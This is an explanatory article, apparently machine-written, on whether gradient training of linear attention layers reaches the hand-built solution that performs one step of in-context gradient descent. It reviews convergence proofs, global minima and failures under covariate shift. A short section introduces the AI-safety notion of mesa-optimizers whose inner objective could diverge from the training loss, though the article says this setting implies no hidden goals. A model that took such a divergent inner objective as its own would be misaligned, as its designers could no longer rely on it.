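# Whether training a transformer reaches the constructed mesa-optimizer solution

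## What the constructed solution is and what it means to converge to it

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and updates each one layer by layer using the others. Large language models are transformers. Around the release of OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, researchers noticed that such a network can often do a new task after a few worked examples in its input, or prompt, even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. This improvement of predictions from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning.

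One explanation is that the network runs a learning algorithm inside its forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made this idea exact by constructing weights by hand that make a simplified attention layer carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, and each step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The existence of such weights can be shown by algebra, but this doesn't imply that training finds them. Training starts from random weights and only reduces the prediction error, and quite different weights might reduce it equally well.

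### Attention, and two ways to pose the training problem

Attention is the part of a transformer layer that carries information between tokens. Three trained matrices turn each token $e_j$ into a query $W^Q e_j$, a key $W^K e_j$ and a value $W^V e_j$. The dot product of token $j$'s query with token $i$'s key is a score for how much of token $i$ should flow into token $j$. In ordinary attention the softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer forms the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by a fourth matrix, the projection $W^P$, and adds the result to the token. Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out and uses the raw scores:

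$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + W^P \sum_i (W^V e_i)\,(W^K e_i)^\top (W^Q e_j).$$

Theorists like this version because its output is a polynomial in the tokens and the weights, which they can expand and average on paper. But it differs greatly from standard transformers, which keep the softmax, run several attention heads side by side, and alternate attention with small non-linear networks.

Most of the theory uses regression prompts, which are lists of input-label pairs followed by one query input whose label the network must predict. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) represents the prompt as a matrix with one column per token: $(x_i, y_i)$ for each of the $N$ examples and $(x_q, 0)$ for the query, with 0 in place of the missing label. For every prompt, the experimenter draws a new weight vector $w$, sets each label to $w^\top x_i$, and penalises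 the squared difference between the network's answer and $w^\top x_q$. Memorising one prompt's $w$ doesn't help with the next, so the network has to recover $w$ from the examples. A 2024 tutorial on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR describes training on freshly generated prompts at every step. This comes close to training on the population loss, the theorists' ideal, which is the loss averaged over the whole data distribution.

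Autoregressive training, which is how language models learn, asks the network to predict each element of a sequence from those before it. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) studied this on sequences of vectors $s_1, s_2, \dots$ In the simplest case, an unknown matrix turns each vector into the next, up to some noise. They drew a new random matrix for every sequence, again to make memorising pointless, and summed the squared errors over all positions. They regard the two formats as different kinds of evidence because regression prompts force the network to learn in context, since every prompt is a small supervised learning problem. An autoregressive sequence has no elements marked as examples or queries, so any learning algorithm that appears there is a by-product.

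### The word "mesa-optimizer"

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the AI safety term "mesa-optimization" for the case where training, itself an optimization process, produces a network that runs its own optimization process. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the inner process is one level below the training algorithm. They called the training algorithm the base optimizer and the inner process's objective the mesa-objective. They worried that, because programmers choose the training loss but not the mesa-objective, the two could agree on the training data but differ on other inputs.

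In work on in-context learning, a mesa-optimizer is an optimization algorithm that a network has acquired through training and runs in its forward pass. It fits a model to the examples in the prompt, and its mesa-objective is the squared error on those examples. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the word to stress that the algorithm comes from training rather than from the architecture. The term does not imply hidden goals here, and even in its original setting Hubinger and colleagues warned against picturing a "subagent" inside the network. The older associations persist, however. Blaine's *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* reproduces a chat in which one reader of the 2022 result reports something close to panic.

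People disagree about whether so small a mechanism should be called a mesa-optimizer. In the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post that summarises the 2022 work, davidad took the result as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that the network contains no general procedure for lowering an objective, only the gradient formula for one particular loss, which cannot be applied to a different one. If that counts, he argued, any program "optimizes" something. He has a point about the word, since Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search among options using an objective that the system explicitly represents, and the layer derived below holds no separate representation of its loss. But his objection is about what to call the formula, and leaves open whether training arrives at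 it.

### One gradient step from one attention layer

Begin with the learning algorithm and forget the transformer for a moment. There are $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a linear model with weight vector $w$. The mesa-objective is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step of size $\eta$ against the gradient therefore gives

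$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \hat y = w_1^\top x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q).$$

The prediction $\hat y$ is a sum over the examples in which each label enters with a weight, the dot product of its own input with the query input. Linear self-attention produces sums of exactly this shape. It only needs scores equal to $x_i^\top x_q$ and values equal to the labels. The ICLR tutorial gives matrices that do this, here for a model that starts at zero:

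$$W^K = W^Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I .$$

The key and query matrices keep the input part of each token and discard the label, so the score is $x_i^\top x_q$. The value matrix keeps only the label and flips its sign. The query token is also included in the sum, but it adds nothing because its label slot holds zero. After the layer, the query's label slot holds $-\hat y$, and multiplying by $-1$ gives the prediction.

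The minus sign comes from how the construction implements a gradient step. A gradient step normally changes the model and leaves the data alone. Leaving the model alone and subtracting the updated model's prediction from each label gives the same loss, and the layer does this: it replaces every label $y_j$ with the residual $y_j - w_1^\top x_j$. A further layer can take the next step from these residuals, provided that its sum runs over the examples only, since the query's label slot no longer holds zero. The final $-1$ makes no difference to training, because flipping a few signs in $W^P$ has the same effect.

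For example, if the pairs are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and the query input is $3$, the right answer is $6$. At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-(2\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 2)/2 = -5$. With step size $0.2$ the weight moves from $0$ to $1$ and the prediction is $3$. With step size $0.4$ it moves to $2$ and the prediction is $6$. The attention layer computes the same predictions differently. Its scores are $1\cdot 3 = 3$ and $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, and the labels weighted by these scores sum to $2\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 6 = 30$. Multiplying this sum by $\eta/N$, which is $0.1$ for the first step size and $0.2$ for the second, gives $3$ and $6$ again.

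The perfect answer at $0.4$ is partly luck. On the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(3,6)$, which follow the same rule, the same layer's weight overshoots to $4$ and its prediction to $12$. The step size is fixed in the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt, and training can at best find a good compromise. The ICLR tutorial derives that compromise in closed form. If $g = \sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_q$ is the raw attention sum on a prompt and $y_q$ is the correct answer, then the best step size from a zero start is $\eta^* = N\,\overline{y_q\, g}\,/\,\overline{g^2}$, where the bars denote averages over prompts.

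### The version for next-token prediction

A sequence contains its own examples: each observation is the input and the one after it is the label. For the model $s_{t+1} \approx \Phi s_t$ with an unknown matrix $\Phi$, von Oswald and colleagues take as mesa-objective at position $t$

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2 .$$

An attention score compares whole tokens, so an input and its label must sit in the same token before one layer can use them as a pair. Their Proposition 1 therefore assumes prepared tokens with three slots, $e_t = [\Phi_0 s_t,\; s_t,\; s_{t-1}]$: a first prediction from some initial matrix $\Phi_0$, the current observation and the previous one. For such tokens they choose

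$$W^P W^V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \eta I & -\eta \Phi_0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W^K)^\top W^Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The single identity block on the right pairs the previous observation in token $t'$ with the current observation in token $t$, so the score is $s_{t'-1}^\top s_t$. The top row on the left computes $\eta\,(s_{t'} - \Phi_0 s_{t'-1})$, which is $\eta$ times the initial model's error in predicting $s_{t'}$ from $s_{t'-1}$. The products of this scaled error and the score, summed over the tokens up to position $t$, equal $-\eta \nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\, s_t$. The first slot becomes $(\Phi_0 - \eta\nabla L_t(\Phi_0))\, s_t$, the prediction after one gradient step, and the other two slots do not change.

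The sequence $1, 2, 4$ contains the same two pairs as the worked example. Starting from $\Phi_0 = 0$, the gradient at the third position is $-10$ rather than $-5$ because $L_t$ omits the factor $1/N$. A step size of $0.2$ now moves $\Phi$ to $2$, which gives a prediction of $8$. At the second position, the layer has only the pair $(1,2)$, so the same step size moves $\Phi$ to only $0.4$ and gives a prediction of $0.8$, where the correct value is $4$. The layer runs one such regression at every position in parallel, using the same $\eta$ for all of them.

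Real sequences consist of plain observations, not three-slot tokens. A transformer that receives them directly must first build the pairs itself, which takes at least one earlier layer that copies each observation into the next token. Anyone who claims that autoregressive training reaches the construction has to specify whether the experimenter or the network prepared the tokens.

### Why the construction is unique only up to rescaling

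The output of a linear layer depends on the four matrices only through two products, $W^P W^V$ and $(W^K)^\top W^Q$. Many theorists therefore train the products directly, and the second is then the merged key-query matrix. Different products can still give the same output, because multiplying one by any non-zero number $c$ and dividing the other by $c$ changes nothing on any prompt. In the worked example, doubling both scores and halving the factor of $0.1$ would leave the answer the same. The ICLR tutorial points out that any of the matrices can absorb the step size, so it has no fixed location in a trained layer. Separate matrices allow more freedom, because any invertible matrix applied to the keys can be cancelled by a matching one applied to the queries.

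Some entries also do no work at all. On a regression prompt only the query's label slot counts in the end, so the upper rows of $W^P W^V$ never touch the prediction, and neither does the last column of the merged key-query matrix, which multiplies the query's zero label. Set those idle entries aside and, for inputs of two or more dimensions, the scale factor $c$ is the only freedom left in the merged form. (With a single number as input there is one more solution. The layer can swap the roles of input and label, use $y_i x_q$ as the score and pass on $x_i$, and the sum in the example is still $30$.)

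"The constructed solution" is thus a family of weight settings that all compute the same function, so it makes sense to say training has converged if it ends anywhere in that family.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

The derivation above shows that a linear attention layer can carry out the gradient step with suitable weights. It does not address whether training produces those weights. Zhang and colleagues note that constructions of this kind leave open how gradient-based training produces models that learn in context. In 2024, Zheng, Huang and colleagues still described convergence to the ideal mesa-optimizer as unclear for practical training in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*.

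A stronger claim is that these weights are a global minimum of the training loss, meaning that the loss is as low as the architecture allows. Whether this is true depends on the data. Suppose that the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix $\Lambda$. Zhang and colleagues point out that a plain gradient step of size one from zero then predicts roughly $x_q^\top \Lambda w$ instead of the correct $x_q^\top w$, and that more examples do not remove the error. A layer does better on such data if it multiplies the step by a matrix that rescales the directions, which is called preconditioned gradient descent. A training run on such data that ends at the plain construction has therefore not minimised its loss.

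Proving that gradient training reaches the minimum is difficult because the loss is non-convex. A straight line between two good settings of the weights can pass through bad ones, and a method that only moves downhill may stop somewhere other than a global minimum. The rescaling freedom alone makes the loss non-convex. With scalar inputs and two adjustable numbers, $a$ for the strength of the value and projection matrices and $b$ for the merged key-query matrix, the step size is $ab$ and the population loss is $\kappa\,(ab - \eta^*)^2$ plus a constant, with $\kappa > 0$. If $\eta^* > 0$, every point on the curve $ab = \eta^*$ is a global minimum. The origin lies halfway between the minima at $a = b = \sqrt{\eta^*}$ and $a = b = -\sqrt{\eta^*}$, and the loss is higher there. It is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss still falls in some direction.

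Theorists usually study training by replacing gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps, which obeys $\dot\theta = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for the weights $\theta$ and the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. In the two-number example, the flow keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so the starting point determines which member of the family training reaches. If training starts with $a = -b$, it converges to the saddle point and never reaches the family. Convergence theorems therefore include conditions on the initial weights. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for one linear layer on regression prompts, gradient flow from suitable random weights finds a global minimum. Later theorems vary widely in strength. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that training brings a layer approximately to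 the form of a hand-built one, despite a non-convex loss. The guarantee in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) holds only when training starts near the set of optimal weights.

Outside theory, the claim that matters most is that practical training reaches the constructed solution. Practitioners take finite steps, estimate the gradient from random batches, and mostly use Adam, an optimizer that normalises each gradient by running estimates of its size. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and a step size that first rose and then decayed. A theorem about gradient flow on the population loss does not directly cover any of these conditions. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) treats what transformers can express separately from how they train, and describes the theory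 of their training as largely open. Where no theorem exists, an experiment can still test whether training reaches the solution for a particular network and dataset. Even where convergence is proven, the result is of little use if approaching the limit would take far longer than anyone trains.

### Four standards for a match

"Reaches" also needs a criterion, and the literature uses several. The easiest is equal loss, which holds if a trained layer's loss converges to that of the construction with its best step size. Equal loss alone is weak evidence, because two networks can have identical losses and disagree on every prompt. In the worked example, where the correct answer is $6$, a step size of $0.2$ gives $3$ and a step size of $0.6$ gives $9$, so both miss by the same amount. Equal loss is decisive only if someone has also proved that a single function attains the minimum.

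Requiring the weights to be equal up to rescaling is the strictest standard, and it is practical to check for one linear layer. A researcher multiplies the trained matrices together, ignores the entries that don't affect the output, divides out the scale, and compares the result with the block matrices above. If they match, the layer computes the same function on all prompts, so no further tests are needed. This method doesn't work for a deep transformer with softmax attention, which has no set of entries that can be compared directly with the construction.

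For such networks, researchers compare predictions, usually on new prompts from the training distribution. The ICLR tutorial uses three measures: the squared distance between the two predictions, the squared distance between their gradients with respect to the query input, and the cosine of the angle between those gradients. The gradients are informative because the construction predicts $w_1^\top x_q$, whose gradient is the fitted weight vector $w_1$. The cosine is the weakest test of the three because it ignores length. The step size changes only the length of $w_1$, so a layer with a badly wrong step size would still score a perfect $1$.

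If a linear attention layer agrees exactly with the construction on training-like prompts, and the training inputs are spread out enough, then it also agrees on all other prompts, because two polynomials that are equal on a whole region are equal everywhere. This is not guaranteed for larger networks. For example, a network trained only on the inputs $1$ and $-1$ could use $x_i^3$ wherever the construction uses $x_i$ and still match it perfectly in training, since the two are equal for those inputs. On the worked example, with step size $0.2$, this network would output $10.2$, while the construction outputs $3$.

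This is why equal predictions on other prompts, such as those with larger inputs or more examples, are a separate standard. The construction also does badly on many unfamiliar prompts, so good performance there can count against a match. In the earlier layer with step size $0.4$ and the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(3,6)$, a network that has converged to the construction answers $12$ for the query $3$. A network that answers $6$ has fitted the right line and must be doing something other than this one gradient step.

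## Convergence proofs for one linear attention layer trained on regression prompts

In 2023 three groups independently found the global minimum of the training loss for a single linear attention layer on regression prompts. One of them, Zhang and colleagues, also proved that gradient flow converges to it.

### Where the global minimum lies

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, drew the inputs from a Gaussian with covariance $\Lambda$ and the task vectors $w$ from a standard Gaussian. They proved that the layer attains its lowest loss with the prediction

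$$\hat y = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\, I .$$

The bracketed term is the weight vector after one plain gradient step of size one from zero, and multiplying it by $\Gamma^{-1}$ gives a preconditioned step. For long prompts, $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$, so this factor undoes the distortion that unequal variances cause in a plain step.

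The remaining terms in $\Gamma$ correct for the randomness of a finite prompt. For five-dimensional inputs with $\Lambda = I$ and prompts of $N = 20$ examples, the bracket equals $\hat\Lambda w$, where $\hat\Lambda = \frac1N\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ is the covariance of the inputs in that prompt. The average of $\hat\Lambda$ is the identity, but the average of $\hat\Lambda^2$ is $1.3$ times the identity because the fluctuations don't cancel when squared. A step of size $\eta$ therefore has a mean squared error of $5\,(1.3\,\eta^2 - 2\eta + 1)$. The error is smallest, about $1.15$, at $\eta = 1/1.3 \approx 0.77$. A full step of size one gives $1.5$, and a layer that always predicts zero gives $5$. Ordinary least squares makes no error on these prompts, since twenty noiseless examples determine five weights, so the global minimum is optimal only within this architecture.

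When the input directions have unequal variances, the correction also changes their relative scaling, because the trace term shrinks low-variance directions most. For example, with two directions of variances $4$ and $1$, and again $N = 20$, the entries of $\Gamma$ are $4.45$ and $1.30$. The layer multiplies the two directions by $0.22$ and $0.77$, where $\Lambda^{-1}$ would multiply them by $0.25$ and $1$. Ahn and colleagues compare the trace term to a regularizer, a penalty against overfitting, because it matters more when the prompt has few examples.

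Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, added noise to the labels and proved a slightly stronger result for isotropic inputs, which have the same variance in all directions. They showed that every global minimum computes one plain gradient step with a particular step size, so a trained layer whose loss equals that of the construction with this step size must make the same predictions.

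Their proof starts from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights and is the best possible predictor for such data. They show that the loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's fitted weight vector and the ridge solution. The layer cannot reproduce the ridge solution, which requires inverting a matrix that depends on the prompt. But rotating all inputs or flipping the sign of all labels leaves the data distribution unchanged. From these two symmetries they deduce that replacing the ridge solution by $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, with the right $\eta$, changes the loss only by a constant. The layer can reproduce this vector exactly, so the global minima are precisely the weight settings that do. Noise makes the best step shorter. In the example with $d = 5$ and $N = 20$, their formula gives about $0.74$ for a noise variance of one, compared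 with $0.77$ without noise.

The preconditioner depends on the distributions of both the inputs and the tasks. When Mahankali and colleagues gave the inputs covariance $\Sigma$ and the task vectors covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, the minimum was a gradient step preconditioned by $\Sigma^{-1}$, with no trace term. The labels matter less. With isotropic inputs, the minimum is still one step of *linear* regression when the labels come from a random non-linear function, such as a neural network with random Gaussian weights, as long as the distribution of functions has the same two symmetries. They suggest this happens because one linear attention layer cannot exploit anything more complex. Finding that a trained layer of this kind computes a gradient step is therefore better evidence about the layer than about the task.

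For deeper networks the results are much weaker. Ahn and colleagues fix most of the weights to zero, so that each layer $\ell$ can only take a gradient step preconditioned by a matrix $A_\ell$. For two such layers with symmetric $A_\ell$ and isotropic data, they show that at least one global minimum consists of two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they show only that the settings $A_\ell = a_\ell \Sigma^{-1}$, with scalar $a_\ell$, include points where the gradient is arbitrarily small, which need not be minima. When each layer may also transform the inputs, they prove the same kind of result for GD++, a variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had found in trained networks. They also prove that the loss can have several stationary points, and acknowledge that they have not shown that all of these correspond to similar algorithms.

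They also trained three such layers with Adam, on five-dimensional inputs and prompts of twenty examples. Over five runs, the loss fell almost to zero and each $A_\ell$ approached $\Sigma^{-1}$ up to scale. This is encouraging, but the zero blocks were fixed in advance and only the $A_\ell$ were trained.

None of these theorems shows that training reaches the minimum. According to the review in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), Ahn and colleagues found the optimal weights but did not prove convergence, while Zhang and colleagues proved global convergence on the population loss.

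### The convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues use noiseless prompts of fixed length $N$. The inputs come from a Gaussian with mean zero and an invertible covariance $\Lambda$ that is the same for all prompts, and each prompt gets a new task vector $w$ from a standard Gaussian. Training is gradient flow on the population loss

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big(\hat y - w^\top x_q\big)^2,$$

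where $\theta$ consists of the two merged matrices, $W^{PV} = W^P W^V$ and $W^{KQ} = (W^K)^\top W^Q$. The layer divides its attention sum by the number of examples. The initial weights must have the form

$$W^{PV}(0) = \sigma \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{KQ}(0) = \sigma \begin{pmatrix} S & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\sigma > 0$ sets the initial scale and $S = \Theta\Theta^\top$ for some matrix $\Theta$, so $S$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Its Frobenius norm $\lVert S\rVert_F$ must be one. One can get such an $S$ by filling a matrix $M$ with random numbers and rescaling $MM^\top$.

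The theorem requires the initial scale to satisfy $\sigma^2 \sqrt d\, \lVert\Gamma\rVert_{op} < 2$, where $\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{op}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. Gradient flow then converges to a global minimum, and the weights converge to

$$W^{PV}_* = c \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{KQ}_* = \frac1c \begin{pmatrix} \Gamma^{-1} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \big[\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma^{-2})\big]^{1/4}.$$

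For $d = 5$, $N = 20$ and $\Lambda = I$, the matrix $\Gamma$ is $(1.05 + 0.25)I = 1.3I$. The condition becomes $\sigma^2 < 2/(1.3\sqrt5) \approx 0.69$, so $\sigma$ must be below about $0.83$. In the limit, $c$ is about $1.31$ and the input block of the key-query matrix is about $0.59\, I$. Their product gives the learned step of about $0.77$.

### How the proof works

Only a number and a matrix change during training. The entries that start at zero stay there, because every term in their derivative either cancels between $w$ and $-w$, which are equally likely, or contains another entry that is zero. Write $a$ for the remaining entry of $W^{PV}$ and $B$ for the input block of $W^{KQ}$. With $g = \frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$, the prediction is

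$$\hat y = a\; g^\top B\, x_q .$$

If one treats the products of the entries of $g$ and $x_q$ as the inputs, this is a two-layer linear network, a network without activation functions. Its first layer is $B$ and its second is $a$. Averaging over prompts gives the loss, up to a constant, as

$$\ell(a, B) = \tfrac12 \Big\lVert \Gamma^{1/2}\big(a\,\Lambda^{1/2} B \Lambda^{1/2} - \Lambda\Gamma^{-1}\big)\Big\rVert_F^2 - \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^2\Gamma^{-1}),$$

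which is smallest exactly when $aB = \Gamma^{-1}$. In the example it is $0.65\,\lVert aB - I/1.3\rVert_F^2 - 1.92$. As a function of the product $aB$ this would be an ordinary convex bowl. The difficulty is that training moves $a$ and $B$ separately, which creates a saddle point at $a = 0$, $B = 0$, as in the two-number example. The proof has to show that training stays away from it.

Gradient flow on $\ell$ follows the equations

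$$\dot B = a\Lambda^2 - a^2\, \Gamma\Lambda B\Lambda, \qquad \dot a = \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^2 B^\top) - a \operatorname{tr}(\Gamma\Lambda B\Lambda B^\top).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $B^\top$ and taking the trace gives the same right-hand side as multiplying the second by $a$, so $\lVert B\rVert_F^2$ and $a^2$ grow at the same rate. Both start at $\sigma^2$, so they remain equal throughout training, and $a$ and $B$ can only vanish together. Layers with this property are called balanced, and earlier theoretical work on deep linear networks also used it.

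Next comes the role of the initial scale. Whenever $a = 0$ the layer answers zero on every prompt and $\ell = 0$. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so if training starts with $\ell < 0$, then $a$ can never reach zero. In other words, the initial layer must already be better than one that always answers zero. Zhang and colleagues bound the initial loss by

$$\ell(0) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert\Lambda\Theta\rVert_F^2\,\big(\sqrt d\,\sigma^2 \lVert\Gamma\rVert_{op} - 2\big),$$

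and the condition on $\sigma$ makes the last bracket negative. The bound isn't tight. In the example, inserting the initial weights directly into $\ell$ gives $0.65\,\sigma^4 - \sigma^2\operatorname{tr} S$. Since $\operatorname{tr} S$ is at least one, every $\sigma$ below about $1.24$ works, so $0.83$ is a safe value rather than a threshold. The same comparison also keeps $a$ above a fixed positive number: near $a = 0$ the loss is close to zero, and training has already gone below that.

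The last step uses the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. For a function $f$ with minimum value $f^*$, it requires that

$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 \ge \mu\,(f - f^*) \quad \text{for some } \mu > 0 .$$

The inequality rules out only points where the gradient is nearly zero while the value is still well above the minimum, so a nonconvex function can satisfy it. Under gradient flow $f$ falls at the rate $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$, which is at least $\mu\,(f - f^*)$, so the gap $f - f^*$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$. The attention loss violates the inequality at the saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is above its minimum. However, the inequality only has to hold along the training path, where $a$ stays away from zero. In the example the gradient with respect to $B$ is $1.3\,a\,(aB - I/1.3)$, and its squared norm is exactly $2.6\,a^2$ times the gap, so a positive lower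 bound on $a$ gives a positive $\mu$. The product $aB$ converges to $\Gamma^{-1}$, and the balance between $a$ and $B$ determines which member of the rescaling family training reaches.

The theorem is useful for identifying where training ends, but its guaranteed convergence rate is very pessimistic. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $S = I/\sqrt5$, the paper's formula gives $\mu \approx 0.001$, so the gap is guaranteed only to shrink by a factor of $e$ in about a thousand units of training time. Solving the equations exactly, which is possible for this $S$, shows that the learned step is within one per cent of its limit after about $2.2$ units.

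### How the limit differs from the construction

For isotropic inputs, the trained layer has $(1 + (d+1)/N)^{-1} I$ where the construction has $I$. The construction leaves its step size open, so the two agree up to rescaling. When the input variances are unequal, the trained layer takes a preconditioned step, so it matches the construction only if one extends the construction by a fixed matrix.

That matrix comes from the training distribution. Least squares works out the covariance of the inputs from each prompt, whereas the trained layer has $\Gamma^{-1}$ stored in its weights and applies it to every prompt. The length of the training prompts is stored there too, because $\Gamma$ depends on $N$. On a test prompt with $M$ examples, the layer predicts

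$$\hat y = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\Big).$$

Zhang and colleagues compare this with the best linear predictor for the task and find an extra error of order $1/M + 1/N^2$. The result also covers labels that are not linear in the inputs. For linear tasks, averaged over $w$, they bound the error by

$$\operatorname{tr}\Lambda\,\Big(\frac{d+1}{M} + \frac{\kappa d^2 + 2d + 1}{N^2}\Big),$$

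where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$. The first term reflects the randomness of the test prompt. The second is a bias that comes from training on short prompts, and more test examples don't remove it.

In the example, the exact formula for $M = 20$ gives $0.89$ for the first part and $0.27$ for the second, which add up to the minimum of $1.15$ found above. An error of $0.27$ remains however long the test prompt is, because the layer's answer approaches $0.77$ times the correct one. Training on prompts of $200$ examples instead would raise this factor to $0.97$ and reduce the remaining error to about $0.004$.

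### Other input distributions

The stored matrix also determines which changes in the data the layer can handle. The layer still works on new tasks, even with noisy labels or a $w$ far from those in training, because the formula works for every $w$. It also works when the query distribution changes, as long as the query does not depend on the examples and the prompt is long.

The layer's predictions do go wrong, however, under covariate shift, a change in the distribution of all the inputs. If the test inputs have covariance $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$, the prediction for a long prompt is close to $x_q^\top \Gamma^{-1}\Lambda_{\text{new}} w$, and the two matrices no longer cancel. If the input covariance in the example doubles to $2I$, the layer still multiplies by $1/1.3$, so its prediction is $2/1.3 \approx 1.54$ times the correct value. If the covariance quadruples, the factor is about $3.1$.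 Least squares gives the correct answer in both cases. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Garg and colleagues found this weakness in full transformers trained on linear regression, and conclude that a network can resemble least squares on familiar prompts while running a different algorithm.

Varying the covariance during training does not fully solve the problem, because the layer still has only one matrix for all prompts. Zhang and colleagues analysed the case where each prompt has a new diagonal covariance matrix with random, independent diagonal entries. They proved that gradient flow again converges to a global minimum, under a modified bound on $\sigma$, but the limit is a compromise between the prompts.

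They work out the case where each variance follows an exponential distribution with mean one and the prompts are very long. The trained layer then multiplies every direction by $E[\lambda^2]/E[\lambda^3] = 2/6$, where $\lambda$ is the variance in that direction, and its average prediction is a third of the correct value. The layer is exactly right only in directions whose variance is $3$. The factor is so small because prompts with large variances dominate the squared error.

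Training on varied covariances works better than training on a fixed one. A layer trained on long prompts with $\Lambda = I$ multiplies by one, so its mean squared error per direction on the varied prompts is $E[\lambda(\lambda - 1)^2] = 3$. Always answering zero would give an error of $1$, and the layer trained on varied prompts has an error of $1/3$. Varied training therefore prevents the worst failures, but the error stays well above zero even on prompts like those in training, however many examples they contain. The layer remains a poor learner even though training provably reaches the global minimum.

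Larger networks do better than a single linear layer. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional inputs, with $40$, $70$ or $100$ examples per prompt and either a fixed or a random covariance. The models trained on a fixed covariance handled random ones of ordinary size but failed when the covariance was four or nine times larger. Training on random covariances improved the results on high-variance prompts, though at nine times the scale the models were still less accurate than least squares. The error also jumped when test prompts were longer than those in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect the position encodings, trained vectors that mark each token's place in the prompt, because the vectors for later positions had never been trained. The formula for one linear layer predicts no such jump, so here the larger models differ from it in more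 than accuracy.

### What the assumptions leave out

The special initialisation is the most serious restriction. The initial value matrix acts only on labels and the initial key-query matrix compares only inputs, so the zero blocks of the construction are in place before training begins. With $S = I/\sqrt5$ in the five-dimensional example, the initial layer is already the construction, with step size $\sigma^2/\sqrt5$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, training only raises the step size from about $0.11$ to $0.77$. For other choices of $S$, training also has to change the shape of the matrix. The theorem does not show in either case that training discovers which parts of the tokens to use.

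The proof also relies on $S$ having no negative eigenvalues, which ensures that a small initial step already points in a helpful direction. If one filled the key-query block with independent random numbers symmetric about zero, the initial step would make the predictions worse about half the time, and the argument that keeps $a$ away from zero would fail at the start. Training might still succeed, but the proof would no longer cover it. Zhang and colleagues leave open other initialisations, stochastic gradient descent and steps of finite size.

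Several later papers keep the same idealisations. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses Zhang and colleagues' initialisation and extends their convergence argument to infinitely long prompts. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) uses gradient flow to describe the early training of multi-head linear attention.

Other work since 2025 drops one or more of the assumptions, but for different problems or with a weaker conclusion. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) starts from ordinary Gaussian weights, arranged in pairs so that the initial output is zero. It analyses training in the kernel regime, where the weights stay so close to their initial values that a linear approximation describes the network. Because the weights move so little, convergence in this regime doesn't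 take them from random values to the construction.

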